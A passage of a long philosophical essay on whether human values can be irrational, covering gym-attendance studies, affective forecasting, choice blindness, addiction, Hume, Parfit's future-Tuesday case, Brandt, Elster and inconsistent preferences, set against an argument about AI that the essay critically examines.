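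Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187, and a fifth of them let at least four months pass. They paid extra for the freedom to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year, because annual contracts ended automatically.

DellaVigna and Malmendier consider nine explanations, several of which would make the members' choices sensible. The sums are too small for a dislike of uncertain bills to matter much. The nuisance of buying a ten-visit pass would explain the choice only if avoiding a few minutes of form-filling were worth more than $70. If members enjoyed feeling virtuous, the annual contract should please them even more, and they should be keener to renew it. Joining in a burst of enthusiasm or forgetting to cancel would explain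 the late cancellations but not the overpayment at the start. Pressure from sales staff could explain a good deal, but not the forecasts in the mall.

That leaves explanations in which people misjudge themselves. A woman who knows she has present bias might choose the flat fee because a free visit is easier to face than a $10 one. But she would also know that she tends to put things off, and DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that she would cancel within about two weeks on average, even if she valued everything in the future at half its worth.

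A woman who doesn't know about her bias can take far longer, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose she has stopped going and loses about $2.33 for every day she doesn't cancel. She would pay $10 to avoid the chore of cancelling, and she gives future payoffs 70% of their full weight. If she waits until tomorrow, the chore feels like $7 instead of $10, a gain of $3, while the extra day's fee feels like 0.7 × $2.33, or about $1.63. So she waits, fully expecting to cancel tomorrow, when she will face the same calculation. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's own version, where the size of the chore varies from day to day, a weight of 70% matches both the average delay of over 60 days and the share of members who take more than four months.

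They conclude that the best explanations involve overconfidence about future self-control or future efficiency. If so, the typical member had a false belief about herself, and perhaps weak resolve. The data give no reason to think she was wrong to want to be fit.

### Paying to bind oneself

One way to find out which ranking a person regards as her own is to offer her a chance to commit herself in advance. If on Monday she agrees to a penalty for staying at home on Tuesday, she seems to side with her plan.

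Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tried this in a field experiment on gym attendance, offering people contracts that penalised them for missing a target and gave them no financial advantage for meeting it. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to be held to a plan. Carrera and colleagues attribute the demand partly to noise in how people valued the contracts and partly to mistaken beliefs about their own self-control. Signing such a contract is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that she stands by Monday's ranking.

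## When people are mistaken about what they want

The gym member may be mistaken about what she wants, rather than just having trouble acting on it. Her beliefs about her own values can be badly formed, like any other beliefs. Suppose this is the fourth gym she has joined, and she felt mostly relief each time she let a membership lapse. If she still believes that fitness matters to her more than almost anything, she is ignoring good evidence. Ignoring evidence about one's own values is ordinary epistemic irrationality, and it is the one clear sense in which someone can be epistemically irrational about values.

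Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people are mistaken about what they want, though much of it concerns slightly different mistakes, such as mispredicting how they will feel about a thing once they have it or misjudging why they chose it.

### Wants that rest on a false belief

The simplest mistake is a false belief about an option. If the gym member avoids the park only because she thinks running ruins the knees, she is wrong about how to get what she wants, and a doctor can correct her without changing what she values.

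A false belief can also support a final end, something a person wants for its own sake. Suppose a man has cared for years about an old friend's welfare, largely because he thinks the friend once took the blame for him at school. Then he learns that another boy did. If his concern fades, he has lost a final end. Hume would have blamed only the belief, and that seems right here. There was nothing wrong with caring about someone for his loyalty, and the man may now want to look up the boy who took the blame.

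Or his concern may survive, because thirty years of friendship have given him other reasons for it. We can't tell from how a desire began whether it still depends on the belief that started it. The obvious test is to correct the belief and see what he wants then, and some philosophers have based theories of what is good for people on an idealised version of that test.

### Predicting how it will feel

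What people want often depends on how they expect to feel if they get it. An assistant professor gives up her weekends to get tenure partly because she expects to be happy with it and miserable without it. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts, and in the best-known experiments people's forecasts were inaccurate.

In 1998 Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 194 students who had never been through a break-up how happy they would be two months after one, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average forecast was 3.89. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly more than the 5.27 the forecasters reported for their current happiness. Assistant professors expected to average 3.42 over the first five years after failing to get tenure, while people who had failed in the previous five years averaged 4.71. However, this last group had only seven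 people, and students who have never had a break-up may be the ones who would take it hardest.

A third study avoided the second problem by following the same people over time. Voters leaving a polling station in Texas in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month after the election for governor. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33. They also hadn't foreseen that they would come to think better of the winner, George Bush, who had not yet taken office. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters for the follow-up.

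These errors have two main explanations. One is focalism, in which people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team's victory and leave out next week's deadlines at work. The other is that people don't foresee how well they will talk themselves into feeling better after a disappointment. This would explain why Gilbert and colleagues found much larger errors for bad events than for good ones.

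Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people were predicting how they would feel about an event, while researchers compared those predictions with how happy they later felt in general. Before the 2008 American presidential election, the team asked students to predict how happy they would be a few days after a win for Barack Obama. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 out of 9. After the election, McCain supporters who rated their general happiness gave much higher ratings than that, but those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory matched the forecast almost exactly.

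Some of the error in these predictions seems to come from the words "in general". When Levine and colleagues asked another group to predict their general happiness after an election, 75% took this to mean how happy they would feel when thinking about the result. In a study of exam grades, adding two questions that clarified the meaning cut the average error by about two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63, among students who did worse than they had hoped.

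Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by about 0.8 of a standard deviation when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay. When researchers asked about the event itself, the overestimate was 0.37 after a delay and roughly zero immediately after the event. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Their corrections raised the last two figures to about 0.5.

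Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) disputed those corrections in their reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, and added an experiment. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. People who read the full article averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not a significant difference. Other readers did something else before rating their feelings. Those who answered a couple of questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who watched a neutral video for two minutes averaged 2.93.

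The third group presumably still cared about the child. Their attention had shifted to other things, and their mood had changed with it. Similarly, a McCain supporter who is enjoying his week is not wrong to think the result matters to him, and he correctly predicted how he would feel whenever he thought about it.

Later findings are mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* lists some studies in which people overestimated their future feelings, some in which they underestimated them, and some in which they were about right. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately than the frequency or duration, and medical students who predicted the strength more accurately were more satisfied with their hospital placements months later.

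People seem to overestimate how much a single event will affect their general happiness. Whether that is a mistake about their values depends on why they wanted the event. If an assistant professor wants tenure only because she thinks it will make her happy, she has overrated it as a means to happiness, and she will still want to be happy when she finds out. If she wants it so that she can finish a history of Ottoman shipping, she may be wrong about how happy it will make her without being wrong about anything she was aiming at.

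Wilson and Gilbert (2003) maintain that people really want to know how happy they will be in the future. If so, a bad forecast of happiness is always a bad guess about what one has most reason to pursue, and *Miswanting*, the title of a chapter by Gilbert and Wilson (2012), is a fair name for the result. But this is a large assumption, since few people vote, for example, mainly to improve their mood.

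### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

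Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, while others mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen. Johansson's thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled their favourite again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

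Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested another explanation, that people notice the swap but say nothing. They ran two computerised experiments with 64 people and swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. In the first, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they identified 83% of the ones they had let pass. Ten of the 41 participants had never objected. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whatever picture appeared. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

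This probably accounts for some of the original effect, but it is hard to say how much. In the first experiment, participants guessed which photograph had scored higher in a competition rather than reporting their own taste. The second used faces and asked about attractiveness, as Johansson and colleagues had, and participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so some participants may have noticed a swap and forgotten it, while others may never have noticed. A card trick is also more convincing than a swap on a computer, because participants who trust their memory have to suppose that a photograph changed in the experimenter's hand.

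Someone who notices the swap and plays along has no false belief about her preference, and someone who mixes up two similar faces has misremembered the faces. A participant may also have hardly had a preference to begin with. Some participants told Grassi and colleagues that a pair had been a 50:50 decision, and people reported swaps less often when they were less confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

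When a preference is that faint, the person may be forming it as she chooses. Some experiments suggest that people like an option more after choosing it, and believing that they chose it may have a similar effect. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports something like the reverse. Participants confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted, because they had reached them by the wrong movement, and this changed their later preferences. Such people are forming a new preference, on poor grounds, about something that matters little to them, rather than misreporting a settled value.

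A person can also be right about what she prefers but wrong about why. For example, a shopper may know that she likes a jam but think she likes it for its fruitiness when she really likes the sugar.

### Wanting without liking

The difficulty in addiction is not usually a weak preference. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it needn't involve a conscious goal.

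Scientists once thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. But rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions still made the usual contented faces when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, although they would no longer eat or drink on their own. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without seeming to enjoy it more.

Robinson and Berridge argue that in some people, repeated drug use makes this system overreact to reminders of the drug, and that the change can last for years. "Wanting" then grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Medicine can have a similar effect. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors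 may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

Not everyone accepts this as the main explanation of addiction. Rival theories give more weight to relief from withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete because it neglects the processes that normally restrain motivation. Even if the theory doesn't fully explain addiction, the difference between "wanting" and liking could still be real.

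A woman who craves whisky and sincerely wishes to stop drinking may know exactly how strong the craving is, how little she will enjoy the drink and how it will harm her. If so, she has no false belief about her values. Two systems in her motivate conflicting actions, and we can't infer from the brain mechanism that the stronger motivation reflects what she values. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that learned to "want" an electrified rod after experimenters stimulated part of their brains whenever the rats encountered it. The rats kept coming back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks still hurt.

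What people enjoy is not a reliable guide to what they value either. A man who sits up every night with his dying mother may hate every hour and still refuse to be anywhere else. If we judged by his enjoyment, we would wrongly conclude that he was mistaken about what he wanted.

Some drug users have false beliefs about their own behaviour. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They often insisted that both were placebos and that they were pressing the two equally, but the records showed that they were choosing the cocaine. It would be strange to conclude that they had a secret final end of receiving cocaine in amounts they couldn't feel.

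### Not knowing one's values and having bad ones

People can simply be mistaken about what they value. A law student, for example, may believe that she wants to be a barrister for its own sake, then realise that she mainly wants her father to be proud of her and that law was the first way to achieve this that came to mind. Her belief about her final end was false, and perhaps unreasonable if the signs had been there for years. But she wanted her father to be proud of her before she recognised it, and she still does. She may change her plans a good deal without changing that end.

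People can know what they want even when what they want is bad. A madman who wants to start a nuclear war knows his own values. Another man may be convinced that he cares only about money, yet keep turning down better-paid jobs to stay near his sister's children. His values are fine, and pointing out this pattern would only correct his beliefs about them.

An observer may have to discount what people say they want, but people who misdescribe their values must still have values.

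### Values that people partly make

Some philosophers would question that last step. Charles Taylor called human beings self-interpreting animals, meaning that how a person understands her feelings and aims helps make them what they are. Before January, the gym member may have felt only vaguely dissatisfied. She was out of breath on the stairs, slept badly, and disliked a photograph of herself. She could have taken this as a wish to be fit, to change her job, or to be ten years younger. By settling on fitness, she partly created the wish. In December there may have been no fact about whether she valued fitness, in which case she could not have been mistaken about it.

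Richard Moran argues that people often answer the question of what they want by considering what would be worth wanting and making up their minds, rather than by searching their minds for a desire that is already there.

This is plausible for new and vague wants, and it fits the experiments in which people's preferences followed their supposed choices. It is less plausible for values someone has held for decades. The gym member couldn't come to value stamp collecting just by announcing it. Taylor also thinks people can interpret themselves badly.

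If some values are partly made in this way, however, correcting a person's belief about her values can sometimes change them. Suppose a friend tells the gym member that she never cared about fitness and is only jealous of her sister. She will probably dismiss this if she has wanted to be fit for ten years. But if she has wanted it for only three weeks, she may accept the description and stop caring about fitness. It will then be hard to tell whether she never cared or stopped caring because of what her friend said.

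## Whether an aim can itself be irrational

The gym member might know exactly what she values, and might even have helped shape that value, but someone could still object that it isn't a sensible thing to value. Few people would say this about fitness. But if aims can be irrational in themselves, perhaps many human aims are, and the third premise of the argument about AI would then have better support than a change in the meaning of a word.

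Philosophers who think that aims can be irrational in themselves usually start by answering Hume.

### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning by itself never moves anyone to act. Reasoning can show how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the answer wouldn't affect what he did if he didn't care about paying. Likewise, nobody minds whether one thing causes another if he is indifferent to both. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but can't supply one. Since only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion (Hume's word for desires as well as emotions), reason can't oppose the passions either. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

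Hume then adds an argument that doesn't depend on what moves people:

1. Being contrary to reason means being contrary to truth.
2. Only something that represents the world can be contrary to truth, in the way that a bad copy differs from the original.
3. A passion represents nothing. A man's anger is a state he is in, and it no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall.
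4. So no passion is contrary to reason.

The woman who thinks her bottle of petrol contains gin has a false belief, but her desire for gin can't be true or false.

Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two looser senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar and is afraid. Or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work, because he is wrong about causes and effects. In both cases Hume blames the belief, and he expects the passion to end once the person sees the error. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

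Hume thinks reason can criticise a preference only when it rests on a false belief. A man could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, without going against reason. Hume can still call the man wicked and want him locked up, because he argues elsewhere in the *Treatise* that moral disapproval comes from feeling.

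People often cite a passage from Hume for the view that rationality is just a matter of choosing good means. Brunero and Kolodny doubt that he held this view, because he also says there that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. A desire-based theorist would disagree, at least if the choice went against the person's strongest desires. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, who thinks that only beliefs can be unreasonable, not desires, intentions or actions. Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading.

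If the sceptical reading is right, Hume's view doesn't support calling people irrational for failing to get what they want. A gym member who knows what she ought to do but stays on the sofa would have done nothing contrary to reason. The argument about AI would then lose its second premise as well as its third.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects the first step of Hume's argument, that reasoning is only about what is true. He argues that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be irrational simply by giving the person no reason to act on it. A follower of Hume will reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because Hume wanted to know how anything could be a reason for a person to act if it had no connection with what that person already cared about. Parfit's best-known answer to this objection is an example.

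### Agony on Tuesdays

Parfit is reluctant to call strange desires irrational. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and neither preference is irrational. Many people can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, which is odd but not irrational. Parfit calls it an excellent whim to want some parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel. He even defends couples who are said to have leapt off precipices at the height of their ecstasy. If they wanted their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy decayed, their desire was unusual but not clearly irrational.

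Then he imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday.

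The example is meant as a case Hume can't explain. The man has no false beliefs, and booking the operation for Tuesday suits his aims. So if he is irrational, the fault must be in what he cares about. Parfit thinks he is irrational, because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, explains the fault as a failure to treat like cases alike.

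Nobody is like this man, and Parfit admits that the case may seem too bizarre to discuss, so he compares it with others. He imagines someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit also imagines a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but cares little about victims a quarter of a mile further away. He thinks both men are irrational because they draw arbitrary lines. He is less sure that the ordinary habits they resemble are irrational, such as caring somewhat less about the future the further away it is.

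The gym member with present bias resembles the man with the twelve-month line. She gives everything from tomorrow onwards half the weight she gives today, so her line falls at midnight. If Parfit is right that his line is irrational, it is hard to see why hers would not be. Her values include the weights she gives to her ends, so her values would be partly irrational.

This may be the best support that premise 3 can get, but it doesn't come from her failure. Suppose the gym were downstairs and a visit cost her only 3 units of effort. On the day, going would be worth −3 + ½ × 8 = +1. She would go every time and get fit, and she would still be halving everything after midnight. (The halving is also an economist's simplification. Her concern may really fade gradually, which Parfit finds easier to defend.)

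Philosophers disagree about which lines are arbitrary. Latham, Miller and colleagues report that most philosophers think it irrational to favour the near future, while many think it rational to prefer one's pains to be in the past. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify calling some ways of caring about time rational and others not. To call a preference arbitrary, we must say which differences are worth caring about, and a follower of Hume would say this depends on what the person cares about.

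### Street's defence

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a paper called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks he seems less irrational once we describe his life in detail. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two ways Street fills in the story.

In the version closest to Parfit's own wording, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We may therefore be reacting to how badly the Monday man treats the Tuesday man, which looks more like cruelty than irrationality.

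In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Some quirk of evolution makes him detached from pain every seventh day, like a monk who can sit calmly with hot coals against his skin. Indy still feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He cares about suffering, but happens not to suffer on that day. To separate not suffering from not caring about it, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine can give him either the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on the real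 Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent to it, and Chappell thinks he then seems as irrational as ever.

Street could accept that the man would choose Tuesday. She holds that people's reasons depend on what they already value, so she can say that he is alien to us and that we feel so sure he is wrong because we care about agony whenever it comes. Chappell acknowledges relying on intuition here. I find the intuition hard to give up, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that agony gives a reason to a man who sincerely doesn't care about it.

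Still, Indy's case is a useful warning. He and Parfit's man both book their worst operations for Tuesdays, so an observer who had only their hospital records might call them both irrational, and would be wrong about Indy.

### Where reasons come from

*Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit, 2001) describes two versions of the desire-based theory. On the instrumental version, a person has a reason to do whatever might help fulfil one of her present desires. On the deliberative version, she has a reason to do whatever she would be motivated to do if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The value-based theory, which Parfit accepts, says that reasons come from features of the things people want. If one ordeal would be more painful than another, its painfulness is a reason to prefer the other.

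Desire-based and value-based theories differ most over final ends. In one of Parfit's examples, a man wants fame after his death for its own sake. A desire-based theorist can't offer him any further reason to want it. A value-based theorist thinks there could be such a reason, or a reason not to want it, and that these are the most important reasons.

The usual objection to the desire-based theory is that it permits too much. Parfit points out that on the instrumental version, it could be rational to do anything, including press the madman's button. The deliberative version partly answers this objection. Sobel explains that if adopting an end automatically gave someone a reason to pursue it, nobody could choose the wrong end, so many desire-based theorists ask what the person would want with far better information. That rules out some ends, though a well-informed madman might still want his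 war. The theorist can then say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, and that calling him irrational doesn't strengthen those reasons.

Korsgaard has pressed a different objection to the value-based theory. Suppose it is a fact that people ought to care about their future agony. The Tuesday man could ask why he should apply that fact to his own choices. If we tell him it is also a fact that he ought to apply it, he can ask the same question about that fact, and so on without end. Brunero and Kolodny describe the reply that he has misunderstood the original fact. If he ought to care, then caring is already required of him, and there is no further question about why he should comply. That seems a fair answer, though it may not change what he chooses.

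Parfit also considers the simpler worry that desire-based theories are the most widely accepted, especially in economics, and that it would be surprising if so many people were wrong. He answers that these theories and their rivals usually lead to similar advice, because most of what people want is in some way worth having, and getting it tends to bring pleasure or relieve distress.

Desire-based and value-based theorists also agree that the gym member has a reason to exercise, regardless of how often she went in March. Desire-based theorists say she has this reason because she wants to be fit, and value-based theorists say she has it because being fit is good for her.

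### Desires that wouldn't survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a middle position, on which desires could be irrational even if nothing was worth wanting independently of what people want. He asked whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought all the relevant information to mind, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a man who grew up poor may still hoard money at sixty, when he has more than he could spend. His desire to hoard is irrational if it would fade once he had properly taken in his bank balance and the reasons he became so anxious. Otherwise it is rational, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

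The Tuesday man might well pass this test, since he already knows all the facts. Parfit would count that against the test. Brandt could answer that if no information can change the man's indifference, it isn't a mistake about anything.

A more worrying objection is that information can destroy a desire without giving any reason against it. Someone who pictured in detail, every day, what happens to food after people swallow it might lose the wish to have dinner with friends. It would be silly to conclude that the wish was irrational. Brandt's defenders can reply that such effects wear off with repetition, and that anatomists still go out to dinner. But whether the effects wear off depends on the person's psychology, and some people might be put off for good.

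Brandt comes closer than Parfit to calling an aim irrational because it goes unachieved, since the gym member would have to face her record along with the other facts. If she dwelt on every evening she had stayed at home, she might stop wanting to be fit, and the desire would fail his test. But many hopeless wishes would pass. A widower can be reminded every morning that his wife is dead and never stop wishing she were alive. The hoarder's desire may also fail the test, even though he has fully satisfied it.

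### Three quicker objections to human wants

HumaneAutomation argued that people's wants are irrational because they have emotional causes. Hume would have agreed about the causes, but said the same of every other aim. He thought some aims don't seem emotional because passions such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. A father setting up a monthly payment for his daughter's education may feel nothing in particular and look much more rational than a gambler, but he is acting on a passion too.

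We distrust a belief that comes only from fear, because fear is a poor guide to whether there is a burglar downstairs. To distrust an aim that comes only from emotion for the same reason, we would have to assume that aims can be correct or mistaken, which Hume denied, and that emotions are a poor guide to which aims are correct. A value-based theorist accepts the first assumption but can reject the second. For instance, a man may discover through grief how much his brother mattered.

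Nobody can derive the wish to be fit from logic. Hume's merchant can't derive his wish to pay his debts from arithmetic either, and no machine could derive a wish for paperclips, or for perfect rationality, from logic alone. If this made an aim irrational, everything that wanted anything would be irrational, and an AI would have no grounds for singling people out. The objection works only if an aim is irrational unless someone can prove it. Even Parfit, who thinks there are reasons to want things, doesn't ask for a proof. He thinks the painfulness of an ordeal is reason enough to want to avoid it.

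The remaining objection is that human wants are too complicated. Yudkowsky and other defenders of the complexity of value thesis hold that no short set of rules captures what people care about, and that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine has all our values except our dislike of boredom, so it finds the best experience and replays it forever.

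If the thesis is true, human values are hard to write down, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to build a machine that respects them. But being hard to write down isn't obviously a fault in the values. The standard example of an irrational concern, "Ignore pain on future Tuesdays", is very easy to write down.

A better version of the objection is that a long list of values might be long because it is full of arbitrary exceptions. Parfit objects to the last three words of "avoid pain except on Tuesdays", and without them the aim is shorter. To make this case, someone would have to show that the extra items in the list make distinctions that aren't worth making. That is easy to believe about Tuesdays, but much harder to believe about the man who loves the street where he met his wife.

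### Sour grapes

Parfit criticises some aims for their content, and Brandt criticises those that can't survive reflection. Neither thinks an aim is irrational because the person doesn't achieve it. Elster is more interested in where aims come from, and failure is relevant to this because people sometimes stop wanting things they can't get.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. This fox is an easy case for Hume, since he has talked himself into a false belief. A harder case is a fox who stops wanting grapes, sweet or sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. It forms because the thing is out of reach, and the person doesn't notice it forming. The supporters of Ann Richards who came to think better of George Bush may have adapted in this way.

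Suppose the gym member gives up in April, and by June she sincerely says that people who fuss about their bodies are shallow. Hume could find nothing wrong with her, since she has no false belief about exercise and no longer wants to be fit. Elster could still fault her because her change of heart had nothing to do with whether fitness is worth having, and she would have turned against music if she had been failing at the piano instead.

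An obvious objection is that an aim can be good even if it has a poor origin. A footballer who wrecks his knee at twenty-four may take up coaching as a consolation and come to love it more than he loved playing. People also have to adjust their wants to what is possible, to some extent, or they would be frustrated all their lives.

Elster agrees that deliberately adjusting one's wants can be wise, and he gives some signs that distinguish this from sour grapes. People who adjust deliberately tend to think better of what they can have, as the coach does, rather than worse of what they can't, as people with sour grapes do. It also helps to see what happens when the obstacle disappears. If a gym opens downstairs and the woman suddenly wants to be fit again, her contempt for fitness probably depended on its being hard to get. If she had learned something about fitness that put her off, she would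 still be put off. This test isn't conclusive, since a sensible person may also set a wish aside while it is hopeless and take it up again later.

So failure can produce a value that we have some reason to call irrational. Here that value is her new contempt for fitness, not her wish in January to be fit. But she now gets what she wants, which is to spend her evenings on the sofa, so someone looking for irrational values among people who keep failing would overlook her. They would be more likely to pick her neighbour, who joined and quit the gym when she did but still wishes she were fit.

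## Whether inconsistent preferences show irrational values

Preferences that are each sensible can still conflict, and economists often mean this when they call people irrational. Experimenters have found many such conflicts since the 1950s. Someone defending the third premise of the argument about AI could therefore argue that human values are irrational because they contradict one another, even if no single aim is foolish.

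### Cycles and money pumps

Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. People can easily break this rule without wanting anything strange. Suppose the gym member is choosing between three gyms and cares about distance, price and equipment. Gym A is the nearest and most expensive, with average equipment. Gym B is the second nearest and the cheapest, with the worst equipment. Gym C is the furthest away, with a middling price and the best equipment. She compares them two at a time and prefers whichever is better on two of the three counts. She therefore prefers A to B for its distance and equipment, B to C for its distance and price, and C to A for its price and equipment.

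The standard argument against such a cycle is the money pump. Suppose she belongs to A. She prefers C to A, so she pays a dollar to swap. She prefers B to C, so she pays another dollar, and she prefers A to B, so she pays a third to get her old membership back. She now has the membership she started with and three dollars less, and her preferences give her no reason to stop trading.

If she knows that all three offers are coming, though, she can escape. Once she has C, she can see that swapping it for B would lead her back to A, and she prefers C to A, so she refuses the second swap. She has then paid one dollar for a gym she prefers to her old one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has described a pump that catches people who think ahead. A dealer tells her that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

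1. Pay a dollar to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

She reasons backwards from the third offer. She would accept it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second offer and get B. So refusing the first offer would leave her with B. She prefers A to B even if A costs her a dollar, so she pays the dollar to keep A. But she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

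She might resolve to refuse all three offers and stick to it. Some philosophers think a rational person can do this. Others object that she would be turning down a gym she prefers when the third offer came, and it isn't clear why an earlier resolution should outweigh what she prefers now.

There is also no such dealer. Defenders of the argument reply that he is only meant to show that her preferences can lead her into a sure loss. That seems fair, but paying him is a loss for her only because she cares about money. Defenders are therefore relying on one thing she values to criticise how she ranks others. The argument would not work against someone who enjoyed changing gyms and thought a dollar a time was a fair price.

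### Allais's gambles

The other rule that people often break is independence, which concerns gambles. If someone prefers one prize to another, she should also prefer a 10% chance of the first to a 10% chance of the second, as long as the remaining 90% is the same in both cases. The rule applies to any other probability too, and the prizes can themselves be gambles.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows:

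| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they would rather have a guaranteed million than run any risk of getting nothing. But they prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because Gamble 4's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower, at 10% instead of 11%.

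No one can have both preferences and maximise expected utility. Let u stand for how much a person values a sum, and let nothing count as zero. Preferring Gamble 1 means that

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m),

and taking 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the opposite, that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). It makes no difference how much she values either sum.

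Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage two questions of this kind over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage was there to present a theory of rational choice that included a version of independence, which his answers violated. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Savage then looked at the gambles in a different way and came to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

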